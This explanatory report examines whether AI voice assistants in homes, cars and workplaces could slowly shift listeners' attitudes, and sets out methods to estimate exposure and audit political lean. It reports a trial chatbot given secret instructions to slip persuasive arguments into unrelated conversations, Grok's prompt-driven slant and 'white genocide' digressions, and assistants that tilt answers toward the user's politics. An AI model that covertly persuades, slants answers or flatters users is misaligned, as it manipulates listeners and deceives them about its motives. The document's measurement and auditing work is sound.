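# Slow persuasion by AI voice assistants in cars, homes and workplaces

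## Ambient assistants and what slow persuasion means

An ambient assistant is an AI system that speaks and listens in a shared or everyday space without anyone opening an app. By late 2026, such assistants answer people through kitchen speakers, car dashboards and the headsets of restaurant staff. People mostly ask them for small things, like a recipe or a route. But people keep hearing the answers, often while busy with something else, and many small remarks might together move opinions in a way that no single remark would. The question is whether many barely noticed exposures to such a voice change what people think over months and years, and how anyone could tell.

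No trial has yet followed people's attitudes through years of living with an ambient assistant. The existing evidence consists of chatbot trials lasting days or weeks and a much older literature on radio and television. Inferring the long-term effects of ambient assistants from this evidence takes several steps, which are easier to follow with real products as examples.

### A speaker, a dashboard and a headset

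Alexa+ is Amazon's assistant for the home, rebuilt around large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) from Amazon and the AI company Anthropic. It is included for the whole household of any US member of Prime, Amazon's subscription programme, and other US customers pay $19.99 a month for the full version (Amazon, 2026). Amazon says people use it to discuss the day's news and settle debates at the dinner table, and that a conversation can run across several days because the system keeps the context. Nearly all of these exchanges start when somebody asks for something. The exception in Amazon's description is an alert about unusual patterns on a Ring security camera. A child or a guest hears answers to questions other people asked, from a device other people chose, though in principle anyone who dislikes the voice can leave the room or unplug the speaker.

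In cars, the main example is Google's assistant, Gemini. Drivers can use it through Android Auto, which runs on their phone and appears on the car's screen, or through "Google built-in", which is software in the car itself. Google began adding Gemini to Android Auto in November 2025 (Kim, 2025, *Gemini is here for Android Auto*) and to cars with Google built-in the following April. More than 250 million cars on the road can run Android Auto (Kim, 2026, *Do more and have more fun with the next generation of Android*), but the number of people who talk to Gemini in one is surely much smaller.

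Drivers mostly have to start Gemini themselves, by saying "Hey Google", tapping a microphone on the screen or pressing a button on the steering wheel (Agnihotri, 2026, *Your car with Google built-in is about to get smarter*). In October 2026 Google gave the Android Auto version access to the driver's calendar, email and photos. With that access, a driver can set a route just by saying, for example, "Take me to my doctor's appointment" (Leong, 2026, *Google Puts Gemini AI In The Passenger Seat To Co-Pilot Android Auto*). The unprompted functions Google announced in May 2026 are practical. One offers a ready-made reply when a friend texts to ask for an address, and another gives lane advice while the car is moving.

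Still, an assistant can add information that nobody asked for when it answers a question. Engadget's *Android Auto's big 2026 makeover is Gemini at its most practical* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a Google employee asked Gemini what a car's front camera was showing. Gemini added that the Transamerica Pyramid, visible in the distance, had been the tallest building in San Francisco for 48 years. That trivia is harmless, but slow persuasion, if it happens at all, would consist of similar asides on more sensitive subjects.

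Drivers can limit how much they hear from a voice assistant by not asking it anything. Android Authority's *Android Auto users say Gemini won't stop talking* also suggests telling Gemini to be more concise. Some annoyed users went back to the older Google Assistant, but that option is disappearing. PhoneArena reported that Google began shutting the older assistant down on phones on September 4, 2026, and Android Auto depends on the phone. Passengers have fewer options than the driver, because they hear whatever the driver asked for until the car stops.

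Carmakers and their suppliers want in-car assistants to speak unprompted more often. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *At CES, auto and tech companies transform cars into proactive companions* (2026) reports that the supplier Bosch promised a "proactive companion" and that an Nvidia executive imagined a car that recognises a girl on her birthday and plays her favourite song before she speaks. These are trade-show pitches, so they are decent evidence of what the industry hopes to sell, but not of what drivers hear now.

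The workplace example is Patty, a voice assistant in Burger King staff headsets that runs on OpenAI's technology. *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets* (Durbin, 2026) described a test in 500 US restaurants, with the wider software platform due in all US restaurants later that year. The Jerusalem Post reported a target of 7,000 North American sites by the end of 2026. Employees can ask Patty how to make a menu item or clean the milkshake machine. Without being asked, Patty also alerts the manager when the drink machine runs low on Diet Coke or a customer scans a code to report a messy bathroom. It listens from the moment a car arrives at the drive-through until it leaves, and picks out phrases such as "please" and "thank you" to assess how friendly the location is. Burger King calls this a coaching aid and denies that it scores individuals, but employee rights groups worry about surveillance.

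Of the people in these examples, the Burger King worker is the least able to avoid listening, because the headset is part of the job and someone else decides what comes through it.

### Repetition, low attention and captivity

People who worry about ambient assistants tend to conflate three features that can occur separately: repetition, low attention and captivity. Repetition means hearing the same voice day after day. A low-salience exposure is a message that someone hears while their attention is on something else, such as the traffic or a pan of onions. A captive setting is a place where a listener cannot easily leave, switch source or stop hearing the voice.

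A product may have only one or two of these features. Alexa+ in a kitchen has plenty of repetition, and probably low attention from people who didn't ask the question, but they can leave the room. Patty has repetition and captivity, but a worker who has asked how many pickles go on a burger presumably listens to the answer. Patty's other known subjects are stock levels and cleaning steps, so it has little occasion to touch on politics, though it might affect a worker's view of the employer. A driver holding a long spoken conversation with Gemini about the history of Lake Tahoe chose the topic and can end the conversation. A passenger who half-hears that conversation every morning comes closest to experiencing all three features at once.

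It matters which feature is present, because different features can have opposite effects on persuasion. Someone who is barely listening may not notice a slanted remark and so not argue with it, but they may also not take it in.

### The captive audience in law

The worry about captive audiences is older than AI, and American courts considered a fairly similar case in the early 1950s. Capital Transit, a private company that ran streetcars and buses in Washington, D.C., began regular radio broadcasts to its passengers in February 1949. A typical vehicle had six loudspeakers, placed so that passengers could hear about equally well wherever they sat. The broadcasts were roughly 90% music, 5% news, weather and civic announcements, and 5% advertising, or about three minutes of it an hour. In a survey that October, 76% of riders favoured the broadcasts and 3% firmly opposed them, though the interviewers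 spoke only to people aboard vehicles that had the radio. Some objectors told the city's Public Utilities Commission that the broadcasts would lead to "thought control".

The commission let the radio stay, and two passengers, Pollak and Martin, challenged the decision in court. The appeals judges of the D.C. Circuit sided with them in *Pollak et al. v. Public Utilities Commission of the District of Columbia* (1951), noting that the radio station had advertised a "guaranteed audience" and that the industry itself called the passengers a "captive audience".

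In 1952 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Public Utilities Commission v. Pollak*. The majority held that a passenger on a public vehicle does not have the privacy of a person at home, and that a few objectors could not override everyone else. It also remarked that there was no substantial claim that the programmes contained propaganda. Justice Black agreed about the music but thought that broadcasting news, speeches or "propaganda of any kind" to the passengers would violate the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Justice Douglas dissented because the passengers could not get away from the broadcasts. He argued that a listener at home can switch off the radio or change the station, and a diner can leave the restaurant, but a man on a streetcar can only sit there and try not to listen. Douglas did not think it mattered that nobody orders people onto streetcars,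 since many thousands had no other way to get to work.

Douglas's dissent has remained influential. In *Captive Audience*, Shapiro credits it with the first argument for the rights of captive listeners, and the Free Speech Center notes that courts and scholars have cited the case more than 1,000 times, as much for the dissent as for the ruling.

The case suggests a useful test of captivity: what the listener would have to give up to stop hearing. It is less helpful on legal questions about assistants, because the constitutional rules at issue bind the government, not private companies. Those rules were relevant only because a public commission had investigated the radio service and let it continue. The case also provides no evidence about slow persuasion, since the surveys measured whether riders wanted the radio, not whether it changed their minds. Douglas wrote that making people listen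 to another's ideas gives the propagandist "a powerful weapon". That is an empirical claim, and it could be wrong, because people who have to hear something may tune it out or come to resent it.

### Attitudes, leans and doses

In this report, an attitude is a lasting favourable or unfavourable view of an issue, a person, a group or a product. A mood or knowledge of a fact is not enough, so a driver who learns the height of a building has not changed an attitude.

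Persuasion is changing someone's attitude through communication. Manipulation is a narrower and more contested idea. It is roughly influence that bypasses a person's judgement, for example by deceiving them, hiding a motive, or exploiting a moment when they can't think clearly. An assistant that says "here is why I would buy the cheaper tyres" and gives honest reasons is persuading. If it praises a brand because the maker paid for the praise, and doesn't disclose the payment, most people would call that manipulation. The distinction is hard to draw for low-salience exposure, because a listener who isn't paying attention isn't exercising much judgement. Researchers can still measure how far attitudes move without settling where persuasion ends and manipulation begins, or whether the change is wrong.

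Slow persuasion can happen without anyone intending it. A lean is a consistent tendency of an assistant's answers to favour one side, whatever the cause. It might come from the company's instructions, the text the model was trained on, or the websites the assistant consults. An assistant whose errors favour each side equally often has no lean.

The dose is the number of leaning remarks that a person hears in a given period. Drift is the gradual change in attitudes that many small exposures cause. A change in someone's views over the years is not necessarily drift, because it may have other causes. For example, someone who grows fonder of electric cars while owning one with a voice assistant may simply have enjoyed the car.

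### How researchers measure a change of mind

The standard way to separate cause from coincidence is a randomised trial. Researchers randomly assign people either to the treatment being tested or to a control group, which gets the ordinary version. Random assignment makes the groups about equal at the start in age, politics, talkativeness and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. News events affect both groups alike. If the groups differ at the end by more than luck would explain, the treatment must be the cause.

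*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports how far two kinds of persuasion moved attitudes toward universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody. Stealth persuasion, meaning undisclosed arguments placed in conversations about something else over eight weeks, moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (SD). Overt persuasion, a single conversation in which the chatbot openly argued its case, moved them by 0.36 SD.

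A standard deviation (SD) is the usual spread of answers in a population. Researchers use it to compare results measured on different scales, such as a five-point scale and a hundred-point scale. If 100 people stood in a line from the strongest opponent of basic income to the strongest supporter, with their views spread in a bell shape, a shift of 0.034 SD would move the person in the middle up by about one place, and a shift of 0.36 SD would move them up by about 14. On the five-point scale in the experiment, these shifts were 0.05 and 0.49 points. When Velez and colleagues treated one of their questions as a yes-or-no ballot, the stealth arguments shifted about 1 percentage point of the vote and the overt conversation shifted 21.

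Each of these figures is an estimate from a sample, and another sample would have given a slightly different one. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The interval for the overt conversation ran from 0.305 to 0.412 SD, so the effect is clearly there and its size is fairly well known. The interval for the stealth arguments ran from almost exactly zero to 0.069 SD, so the true effect could be double the estimate or close to nothing.

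The 0.034 SD is an intention-to-treat effect, which is the average difference between everyone assigned to the treatment and everyone assigned to the control, whether or not they received it. This matters a good deal for assistants that people can ignore. Many people in the stealth group never heard anything about basic income. Being in that group raised the share of people who got at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the assignment had no effect on the people it failed to reach, the effect on those it did reach is 0.034 divided by 0.51, or about 0.07 SD.

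The assignment effect is the right figure for a regulator who wants to know how a slanted assistant would affect a whole population, since many people would also miss the slanted remarks in real life. The larger figure shows how strong the remarks are. Anyone who treats the assignment effect as the strength of the remarks and then adjusts for how few of them people hear counts the missed remarks twice.

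### From one remark to a year of them

These pieces fit together in a simple chain:

drift = dose × effect per remark × retention

The effect per remark is how far one leaning remark moves the average listener, in SD. Retention is the share of an initial attitude change that remains after a given time. If people move by 0.1 SD today and are still 0.04 SD from where they began a month later, retention at one month is 40%. Because the links in the chain are multiplied, one link near zero makes the drift near zero, even if the others are large. The chain also simplifies by assuming that the hundredth remark has the same effect as the first. Listeners might instead grow bored with a repeated point, or might come to believe it because it is familiar.

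A listener who hears ten answers a day from one assistant, some in the kitchen and some in the car, hears 3,650 a year. Most are about timers and traffic, where there is no side to take, so only some could persuade. In an invented example, one answer in ten leans the same way on the same issue, each leaning answer moves the listener by 0.001 SD, and half of that movement remains at the end of the year. The drift is then 365 × 0.001 × 0.5, or about 0.18 SD, half of what the single overt conversation achieved. If only one answer in a thousand leans and the other numbers stay the same, the listener hears three or four leaning answers a year and the drift falls to about 0.002 SD, which is too small for any realistic trial to detect.

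## Counting how often an assistant could influence a listener

The dose is easy to guess badly. For one listener and one issue, the sum is:

dose = answers heard × share of answers that touch the issue × share of those that lean

The same listener as before gets ten answers a day, or 3,650 a year. If 2% of them touch the issue, that makes 73. If half of those lean the same way and the rest are neutral, the listener hears about 36 leaning answers a year, or 0.7 a week. Any answers that lean the opposite way would have to be subtracted from that total.

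Nobody has published all three numbers for an ambient assistant. Usage data give a rough idea of the first and some hints about the second. The third depends on what the assistant says, so "half" is an assumption until somebody checks its answers.

### Who lives or drives with an assistant

In January 2026, 39% of Americans aged 12 and over, or about 112 million people, owned a smart speaker, according to an online survey of 2,050 people reported in Edison Research's *The Infinite Dial 2026 Presentation* (2026). Ownership had been between 33% and 36% for the previous five years. A month later, Pew Research Center's *Roughly 1 in 3 U.S. adults have a smart speaker* (2026) put the share at 35% of adults. In the UK, 41% of households had one in 2024, according to *Audio listening in the UK 2025* (2025) by Ofcom, the communications regulator. Counting households makes more sense here, because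 a child who doesn't own a speaker still hears the one in the kitchen.

Voice assistant use in cars is harder to count, because many people have the equipment and never talk to it. Edison Research found that among American adults who had been in a car in the previous month, 41% had Apple CarPlay or Android Auto in their main vehicle and 34% used it, though that may only mean looking at a map. Ofcom asked more directly about voice and found that 54% of UK adults had used a voice assistant in the past three months. Of those, 13% said they used one in their car, or about 7% of all adults.

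People do spend a lot of time listening in cars, though. The radio trade magazine RedTech (2026) cites Ofcom's estimate that UK audiences listen to about 260 million hours of radio a week in cars and vans. Spread over the roughly 57 million people aged 15 and over, that is about 40 minutes a day each, including people who never get into a car. Ofcom (2026) reported that the share of radio listening that happens in vehicles has grown from a fifth in 2022 to a quarter. Radio presenters and musicians currently fill those 40 minutes, so the figure is better read as an upper limit on the time an in-car assistant could fill than as an estimate of what it fills now.

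### How often people talk to it

Amazon mostly publishes growth rates without the totals that would make them useful. Tom's Guide's *I asked the VP of Alexa+ about Amazon's AI* (2026) reports that Alexa+ had tens of millions of customers in January 2026, and that they used it two to three times as often as the older Alexa. In March, an Amazon director gave a similar figure, twice as often, in Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing* (2026). Neither article gives the actual number of requests.

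Amazon came closer to a total at the Japanese launch of Alexa+ in October 2026. In the transcript published as *生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！* (2026), an Amazon manager says that Japanese customers had nearly 30 billion interactions with Alexa over three years, or about 27 million a day. She gives the number of customers only as "millions", and one customer may be a whole family. The average would be about nine interactions a day per customer if there were three million customers, or three if there were nine million.

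More than 350 million people used Alexa for Shopping in the year to mid-2026, according to Customer Experience Dive (2026). That product is the shopping assistant Amazon used to call Rufus, so the figure doesn't measure how many people talk to a speaker.

An individual user can have well over nine interactions a day. *Interacting with Alexa* (Senette, 2026) followed one Italian adult with Down syndrome who lived with an Alexa speaker for nine months. Apart from August, when the device was off, this user generally had 600 to 850 interactions a month, or roughly 20 to 28 a day, and use did not decline as the novelty faded. The case shows that heavy use can last for most of a year, but one person does not represent the public, and some of the interactions were repeat attempts after Alexa misunderstood.

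Ten answers a day therefore looks plausible for someone whose household uses its speaker regularly, but too high for someone who only sets one timer a day. It may also be too high for a household that talks to its speaker fairly often, because many requests get no real answer.

### What people ask for

Ammari and colleagues, in *Music, Search, and IoT* (2019), analysed 193,665 commands from 82 Amazon Alexa devices and 65,499 from 88 Google Home devices. The most common categories were music, search and the control of connected household devices such as lights. The data predate assistants that run on large language models, so they are a baseline for the older products and don't describe Alexa+.

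Mozilla's account of the same research adds that people asked for jokes, weather reports and timers, and asked the speaker to turn the volume down nearly twice as often as up. A request to turn the volume down counts as a command in a log, but the assistant only lowers the volume and perhaps confirms it, so it has no opportunity to favour one option or view over another.

Newer evidence looks similar. UK owners told Ofcom that they used their speakers for streamed music (63%), live radio (57%), weather reports (40%), alarms and reminders (39%), answers to questions (38%) and news reports (24%). These are shares of owners who ever do each thing, so someone who asks for the news once a month counts the same as someone who asks every morning. Senette counted requests and found that music was the most common, followed by device control, while questions seeking information made up a comparatively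 small share. Amazon reported 2.6 billion smart-home actions in Japan in one year, which would be about a quarter of all interactions if the company counts both in the same way.

The assistant's own speech makes up an even smaller share when measured in hours. Live radio accounts for 55% of the time UK adults spend listening through smart speakers, and streamed music for another 36%. A speaker that plays for three hours a day might contain only a minute or two of the assistant talking. By early 2026, smart speakers accounted for 19% of all UK radio listening, according to Ofcom's *Communications Market Report 2026* (2026). A radio presenter's opinions may well influence people, but they are not the assistant's and shouldn't be counted in its dose.

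Only a minority of people use any version of these products for news and opinion. An older survey by the pollster YouGov and the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford University, found that 2.2% of internet users across 18 markets used a smart speaker to get news, according to a summary carried by NIMA, a Dutch marketing association. In 2026, the Reuters Institute found that weekly use of AI chatbots for news had risen from 7% to 10% globally in a year. People mostly use these chatbots on screens, but the trend matters for speakers because they now run the same kind of model.

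Amazon's account of Alexa+ broadly supports this pattern. Its director told Modern Retail that most customers on the Alexa.com website have "rich conversations" in which they share opinions or make personal decisions. He saw some of these conversations on Echo speakers too, but quick, practical requests, such as for recipe substitutions and music, were more common there. He also said that customers made three times as many purchases through their devices as with the old Alexa, and asked for recipes five times as often. So a speaker that almost never discusses abortion may mention brands of olive oil every week. It could have far more chances to influence what a listener thinks of a consumer product than what the same listener thinks of a political issue.

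### How often a political issue comes up

No company has published the share of spoken requests that concern a given political issue. The best substitute data come from text chatbots. In the eight-week experiment on universal basic income (UBI), Velez and colleagues also classified the topics people discussed on their platform. They compared the results with Anthropic's published analysis of 250,000 US conversations with its chatbot, Claude, from the last week of September 2026.

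The table applies those shares to a listener who hears ten answers a day and keeps the assumption that half of the relevant answers lean the same way.

| Topic | Share of chatbot conversations | Answers on the topic per year | Leaning answers per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday money and work | 4.5% | 164 | 82 |
| Economic problems | 1.8% | 66 | 33 |
| War in Iran | 0.7% | 26 | 13 |
| Elections or voting (Claude) | 0.51% | 19 | 9 |
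| Immigration | 0.3% | 11 | 5 |
| Abortion | 0.04% | 1.5 | 0.7 |

The 2% in the worked example is close to the figure for economic problems, a broad and common topic. It would be far too high for abortion, where the same listener would hear an answer that leans to one side about once every 16 months. Requests for a voting recommendation were rarer still, at about 0.01% of Claude conversations.

Counting politics, public policy and social issues of any kind would raise the estimate to around 105 leaning answers a year, since about 5.75% of the Claude conversations touched on these topics. But those answers would be spread across dozens of subjects. They could have a combined influence only if the assistant favoured the same broad side on most of them and listeners connected a remark about rent control with one about policing.

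The worked example can also be checked against a chatbot that was trying to persuade people, under secret instructions to look for openings. People in the stealth group had about 65 conversations each over the eight weeks, and the chatbot raised UBI in about 3.4% of them, or a little over two per person. At that rate, it would raise UBI 14 or 15 times in a year. The worked example assumes 36 leaning remarks a year, about two and a half times as many, because its listener hears 70 answers a week, while the participants had about eight conversations a week.

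### Why a speaker may differ from a chatbot

Chatbot data probably overstate politics' share of speaker requests, because people also ask speakers to do things they don't ask of chatbots, such as dimming the lights. If four in five spoken requests are for music, timers and switches, a topic that fills 2% of chatbot conversations might fill 0.4% of speaker requests, even if people discuss it the same way on both. The listener in the example would then hear about 7 leaning remarks a year instead of 36.

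The people also differ. Velez and colleagues recruited registered voters who were more politically engaged than voters in general, and paid them for each week they held at least ten conversations. Their platform also suggested economic topics during the last part of the experiment. The Claude sample dates from a few weeks before the US midterm elections, so its figure for elections and voting is presumably higher than it would be further from an election.

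Other differences push the shares up. The classification treats a chatbot conversation as one unit, even if it includes many replies. A ten-minute argument about immigration might contain eight answers on the topic, whereas a spoken question usually gets one. If families do use Alexa+ for dinner-table debates, as Amazon suggests, political talk on speakers could become more like political talk on chatbots, but with several people listening.

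### People who hear answers they did not ask for

Assistant use is usually recorded as a log of commands from one device or account, which shows what people requested but little about who was listening. Garg and Sengupta (2020), in *He Is Just Like Me*, studied parents and children partly because the main earlier studies had examined long-term use only at the household level. A household total cannot show whether a nine-year-old made most of the requests, or whether she was in the room when her father made his.

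Dividing the total number of answers by the number of residents undercounts how many each person hears. If a speaker gives a family of four 20 answers a day, division gives five per person. But if each person asks five questions and is within earshot for half of the other 15, each hears 12 or 13 answers a day, about two and a half times as many. The gap is wider in a car, where three silent passengers hear every answer the driver gets.

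People in the same home can receive very different doses. A teenager who wears headphones at breakfast hears nothing, while a grandfather who spends most of his day in the kitchen may hear everything the assistant says. Bystanders will hear only part of some remarks, such as half a sentence over a running tap. A fair estimate of dose needs separate figures for how many remarks people could hear and how many they took in, and command logs contain neither.

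News briefings are difficult to count for a different reason: a single request, such as "What's the news?", may return half a dozen stories. In the Ofcom survey, 38% of smart speaker users said they never used the device for news, and only 17% said they always knew who provided it. Seven in ten had never changed the default provider of news or music, and most of those didn't know they could. Any slant in a bulletin comes from the broadcaster that wrote it, but the company behind the speaker chooses which broadcaster most people hear. An assessor should count briefings separately, by story rather than by request.

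Researchers who look only at what users said can also miss the assistant's unprompted speech. Senette's log included both the participant's requests and the assistant's reminders to take medication, put on glasses before leaving home and go to the bathroom. These reminders had an obvious purpose and did not concern anything contested, but they show that an assistant can talk to somebody every day without waiting for a question.

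### What the companies could count

Companies that run assistants have most of the data that outside researchers lack. *Using Amazon Alexa APIs as a Source of Digital Evidence* (2020), a guide to what investigators can recover from an Alexa account, describes a list of past voice interactions. Each entry includes the time, the device, a transcript of the command, data about the response and an identifier that leads to the audio recording. Some recordings exist even when Alexa carried out no command, and these may include background noise.

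With records like these, Amazon could count how many answers a typical kitchen speaker gives per day, what share concern immigration, and how many of them nobody requested. It could also compare these figures for Echo speakers and the website. When Modern Retail asked how use differed across Echo speakers, the website and the mobile app, Amazon's director declined to say where it was strongest. Google could make the same counts for Gemini in cars.

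Privacy is a stronger objection to releasing transcripts, which can reveal a great deal about a family, than to releasing totals. Anthropic's analysis of Claude conversations reported the share of conversations on each topic without publishing anyone's messages, and a speaker company could do the same by topic and type of device. The company would still know little about bystanders. Amazon, for example, knows which speaker answered a request, but usually not whether two children were also in the room. Researchers could fill that gap by having a small panel of households keep diaries of who was in the room, then multiplying the company's totals by the average number of listeners per request.

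### When the assistant speaks first

So far the count has depended on what people choose to ask. But if an assistant speaks unprompted, the company can decide how often an issue comes up.

Suppose the assistant in the worked example starts adding five unprompted remarks a day. If these resemble its ordinary answers, 2% will be on the issue and half of those will lean, which adds 18 leaning remarks a year. The yearly total rises from 36 to about 55, or roughly one a week. This increase of half is proportional to the extra talking.

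Now suppose that one of the five remarks is a daily news comment that always concerns the issue, while the other four are about the weather and the school run. If half of the news comments lean, they add about 182 leaning remarks a year to the original 36, for a total of about 219, or 4.2 a week. That is six times as many leaning remarks as before, although the listener hears only 50% more speech.

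| Version of the example | Leaning remarks per year | Per week |
|---|---|---|
| Ten answers on request | 36 | 0.7 |
| Plus five unprompted remarks on the usual mix of topics | 55 | 1.1 |
| Plus five unprompted remarks, one of them always on the issue | 219 | 4.2 |

A company can get part of this effect without making its assistant interrupt people. After five weeks of the UBI experiment, only a third of the stealth group had encountered the subject. Velez and colleagues then put an economics story in everyone's daily digest and offered economic topics as conversation starters on the home page. Over the remaining three weeks, the share who had encountered it rose to 60%. Users still decided what to talk about, but the platform had made conversations about economics easier to start. A voice assistant could do something similar by ending its morning greeting with an offer to explain the latest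 unemployment figures.

There is probably a limit to how often a company can have a home speaker bring up political topics such as tax policy, because people can unplug it. Workers wearing a headset don't have that option, so frequent unprompted remarks about an employer or a union would be easier to sustain at work.

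## Checking whether an assistant's answers favour one side

The worked example assumes that half of the assistant's answers on an issue lean the same way. An audit can replace that assumption with a measurement. Auditors ask the assistant many questions, score the answers and check whether the scores favour one side. Answers can lean for four main reasons: the model's training, the provider's instructions, commercial interest and a tendency to agree with the user.

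### Where a lean comes from

Training is the hardest cause to document. A model learns from text and then from feedback on its answers, and either can bias it unintentionally. The best evidence is indirect and comes from Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI. Musk thought Grok was too "woke", and xAI rewrote its instructions several times in mid-2025. The New York Times asked Grok 41 political questions under the old and new instructions. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) reports that by July 11, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, but about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. Musk presumably didn't want the shift to the left, so training may have given Grok a slant on those issues that instructions couldn't easily remove.

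A system prompt is text that the provider places before every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. Editing it can change an assistant's answers quickly and with little effort. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that a version of Grok for businesses, which runs without xAI's editorial instructions, answered the same questions much more neutrally.

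The crudest example came on May 14, 2025, when for a few hours Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated replies. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) describes how a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics and Grok supplied them, then discussed attacks on white farmers. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), the company said someone had got around its review process, and it promised more checks.

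In September 2024, a video spread on X in which a woman asked Alexa why she should vote for Donald Trump in the US presidential election, and it replied that it couldn't promote a candidate. When she asked about Kamala Harris, it praised Harris's record. The Washington Post's *Amazon's Alexa favored Harris over Trump after AI upgrade* (2024) traced the unequal answers to a language-model component that Amazon had added the year before to make Alexa more accurate. Amazon's staff had written overrides, which replace the model's answer with a fixed refusal, for Trump and Joe Biden but not for Harris. A source quoted in Fox Business' *Amazon Alexa's pro-Harris responses weren't pre-programmed* said Harris had no override because so few people asked about her, with 225 requests for reasons to vote for her in 43 days, against 14,000 for Trump. Amazon added the missing override within two hours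 of the video being posted.

Listeners heard lopsided answers, but the video doesn't show whether the model itself preferred Harris. Without the override, Alexa might have praised Trump just as warmly.

The third possible cause is money. In June 2026 Amazon introduced ads on Alexa+ that let a customer see an ad and buy the product in one conversation. In an example from Amazon Ads' *Order a pizza or buy concert tickets* (2026), a customer asks for dinner ideas, sees an ad for Papa Johns on an Echo Show screen and starts an order. Alexa remembers the customer's favourite toppings and suggests a large pepperoni. The customer can see that this is an ad, and nothing in the announcement suggests that advertisers can pay to change Alexa's ordinary answers.

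Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* warns that when an assistant recommends an airline, a traveller can't tell whether the airline suits them or paid for the mention. The essay reports that many ChatGPT users already suspect paid placements, but their suspicion doesn't show that any exist. The researchers Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn predict an "intention economy", in which companies forecast what people are about to want, influence it and sell that information before people have made up their minds. Conversations would help companies do this, because what people say and how they say it reveals more than their clicks. The researchers' evidence is mostly published research and hints from technology companies, and the University of Cambridge's account of their work describes the intention economy as an "aspiration" for the industry at present. Politics may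 be partly off limits, because OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) bars political ads from ChatGPT. That leaves consumer products, which people also ask smart speakers about far more often than politics.

The fourth cause is agreement with the user. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested six assistants from six developers and varied the political identity of the person asking. Grok accommodated conservative users and gave liberals centrist answers. An assistant that agreed with both sides equally would be harder to detect, because the opposing slants would cancel out in an audit that averaged over all users. In a shared kitchen, the rest of the family would hear answers slanted towards the views of whoever was asking.

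### Running an audit

Auditors should draw their prompts from real use, including non-political use. Grok's digression about South Africa turned up in a reply about baseball, so a test made up entirely of political questions would have missed it. Auditors should also test both sides of each topic, even if people rarely ask about one of them. Amazon apparently decided which candidates needed an override by how often people asked about them, and so it missed Harris.

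The next step is to write matched pairs, which are questions that differ only in the side they name. One pair, "Why should I vote for Donald Trump?" and the same question about Harris, was enough to expose Alexa's problem. The set should also include negative versions, such as why not to vote for each candidate. Alexa declined to give reasons to vote for Trump, but the Post reports that it listed reasons not to.

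Auditors should then ask the questions aloud, using the product people have at home or in the car. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) compared text and audio questions on five models. With audio, every model's answers depended more on the language of the question and the order of the answer options, neither of which should matter. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score for sensitivity to option order roughly doubled, from 0.085 to 0.173. This score measures instability rather than political slant, but the increase means that a finding of no slant in text may not hold for speech. Different devices can also give different answers. Before Amazon's fix, Fox Business' *Amazon Alexa gives starkly different answers when asked why to vote* found that an Echo Show did not strongly favour either candidate. When asked why to vote for Trump, it gave the date of the 2020 election.

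Each question needs several repeats, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. People or another AI model then score the answers, ideally without knowing which version of the assistant produced them. They should record at least five things:

- **Refusal:** whether the assistant answered at all. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* scores this separately from the position taken, and Alexa's answers in 2024 show why.
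- **Stance:** which side the answer supports, if any.
- **Omissions:** what it leaves out. An answer about rent control might mention cheaper rents but not the risk that developers build fewer flats. A scorer is more likely to notice this with the paired answer alongside.
- **Order:** which side comes first. This probably matters more in speech, because someone who turns on a tap halfway through hears only the first argument.
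- **Tone:** loaded words, and in a voice product also the delivery, which a transcript loses.

A simple scale is enough for most of these checks. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) uses an AI judge with instructions to compare answers on a left-wing and a right-wing topic, give a bias score from 0 to 2 and say which side the bias favours.

Finally, auditors have to repeat these checks whenever the product changes, which can be often. Grok once answered that misinformation was the greatest threat to Western civilisation. Musk promised to fix that by morning, and the answer became low fertility rates, according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). xAI changed Grok's instructions at least three times in the first half of July 2025. A yearly audit would have caught one version and missed the others, which is a reason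 to monitor assistants continuously.

Asking the same questions each time lets auditors compare versions of an assistant, but a company can correct its answers to those questions without correcting others. In October 2024 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact reported wrong answers from Alexa, and Amazon said it was working on them. When Full Fact asked the same questions again, the errors had gone, but new questions produced new errors (Full Fact, *Amazon's Alexa has been giving more incorrect answers attributed to fact checkers*, 2024). So auditors need both a fixed set of questions and some that the company has never seen.

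Even when an assistant's answers have really changed, the cause can be hard to identify. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) leaves open how to separate the effects of model updates, new restrictions and outside events. For example, an assistant that searches the web may answer differently because the news has changed.

### How many answers an audit needs

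Suppose that 50% of the old version's answers on an issue favour one side, and the auditors want to detect a rise to 55%. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real rise, the number of scored answers they need from each version is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,560

The first bracket sets the false-alarm risk and the chance of detecting a real rise. The second is the random variation in the two percentages. The last number is the size of the rise, and because it is squared, halving the rise roughly quadruples the number of answers needed.

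The last column of this table applies each rise to the listener in the worked example, who hears 73 answers a year on the issue.

| Share favouring one side | Scored answers needed per version | Extra leaning answers heard per year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 52% | 9,800 | 1.5 |
| 50% to 55% | 1,560 | 3.7 |
| 50% to 60% | 384 | 7.3 |
| 50% to 70% | 90 | 15 |

Auditors need more than 3,000 answers across two versions of an assistant to detect a change that adds fewer than four remarks favouring one side to what a listener hears in a year. At 30 seconds per question, this takes 26 hours, which is tedious but feasible with recorded questions. They also have to collect the old version's answers before an update replaces it.

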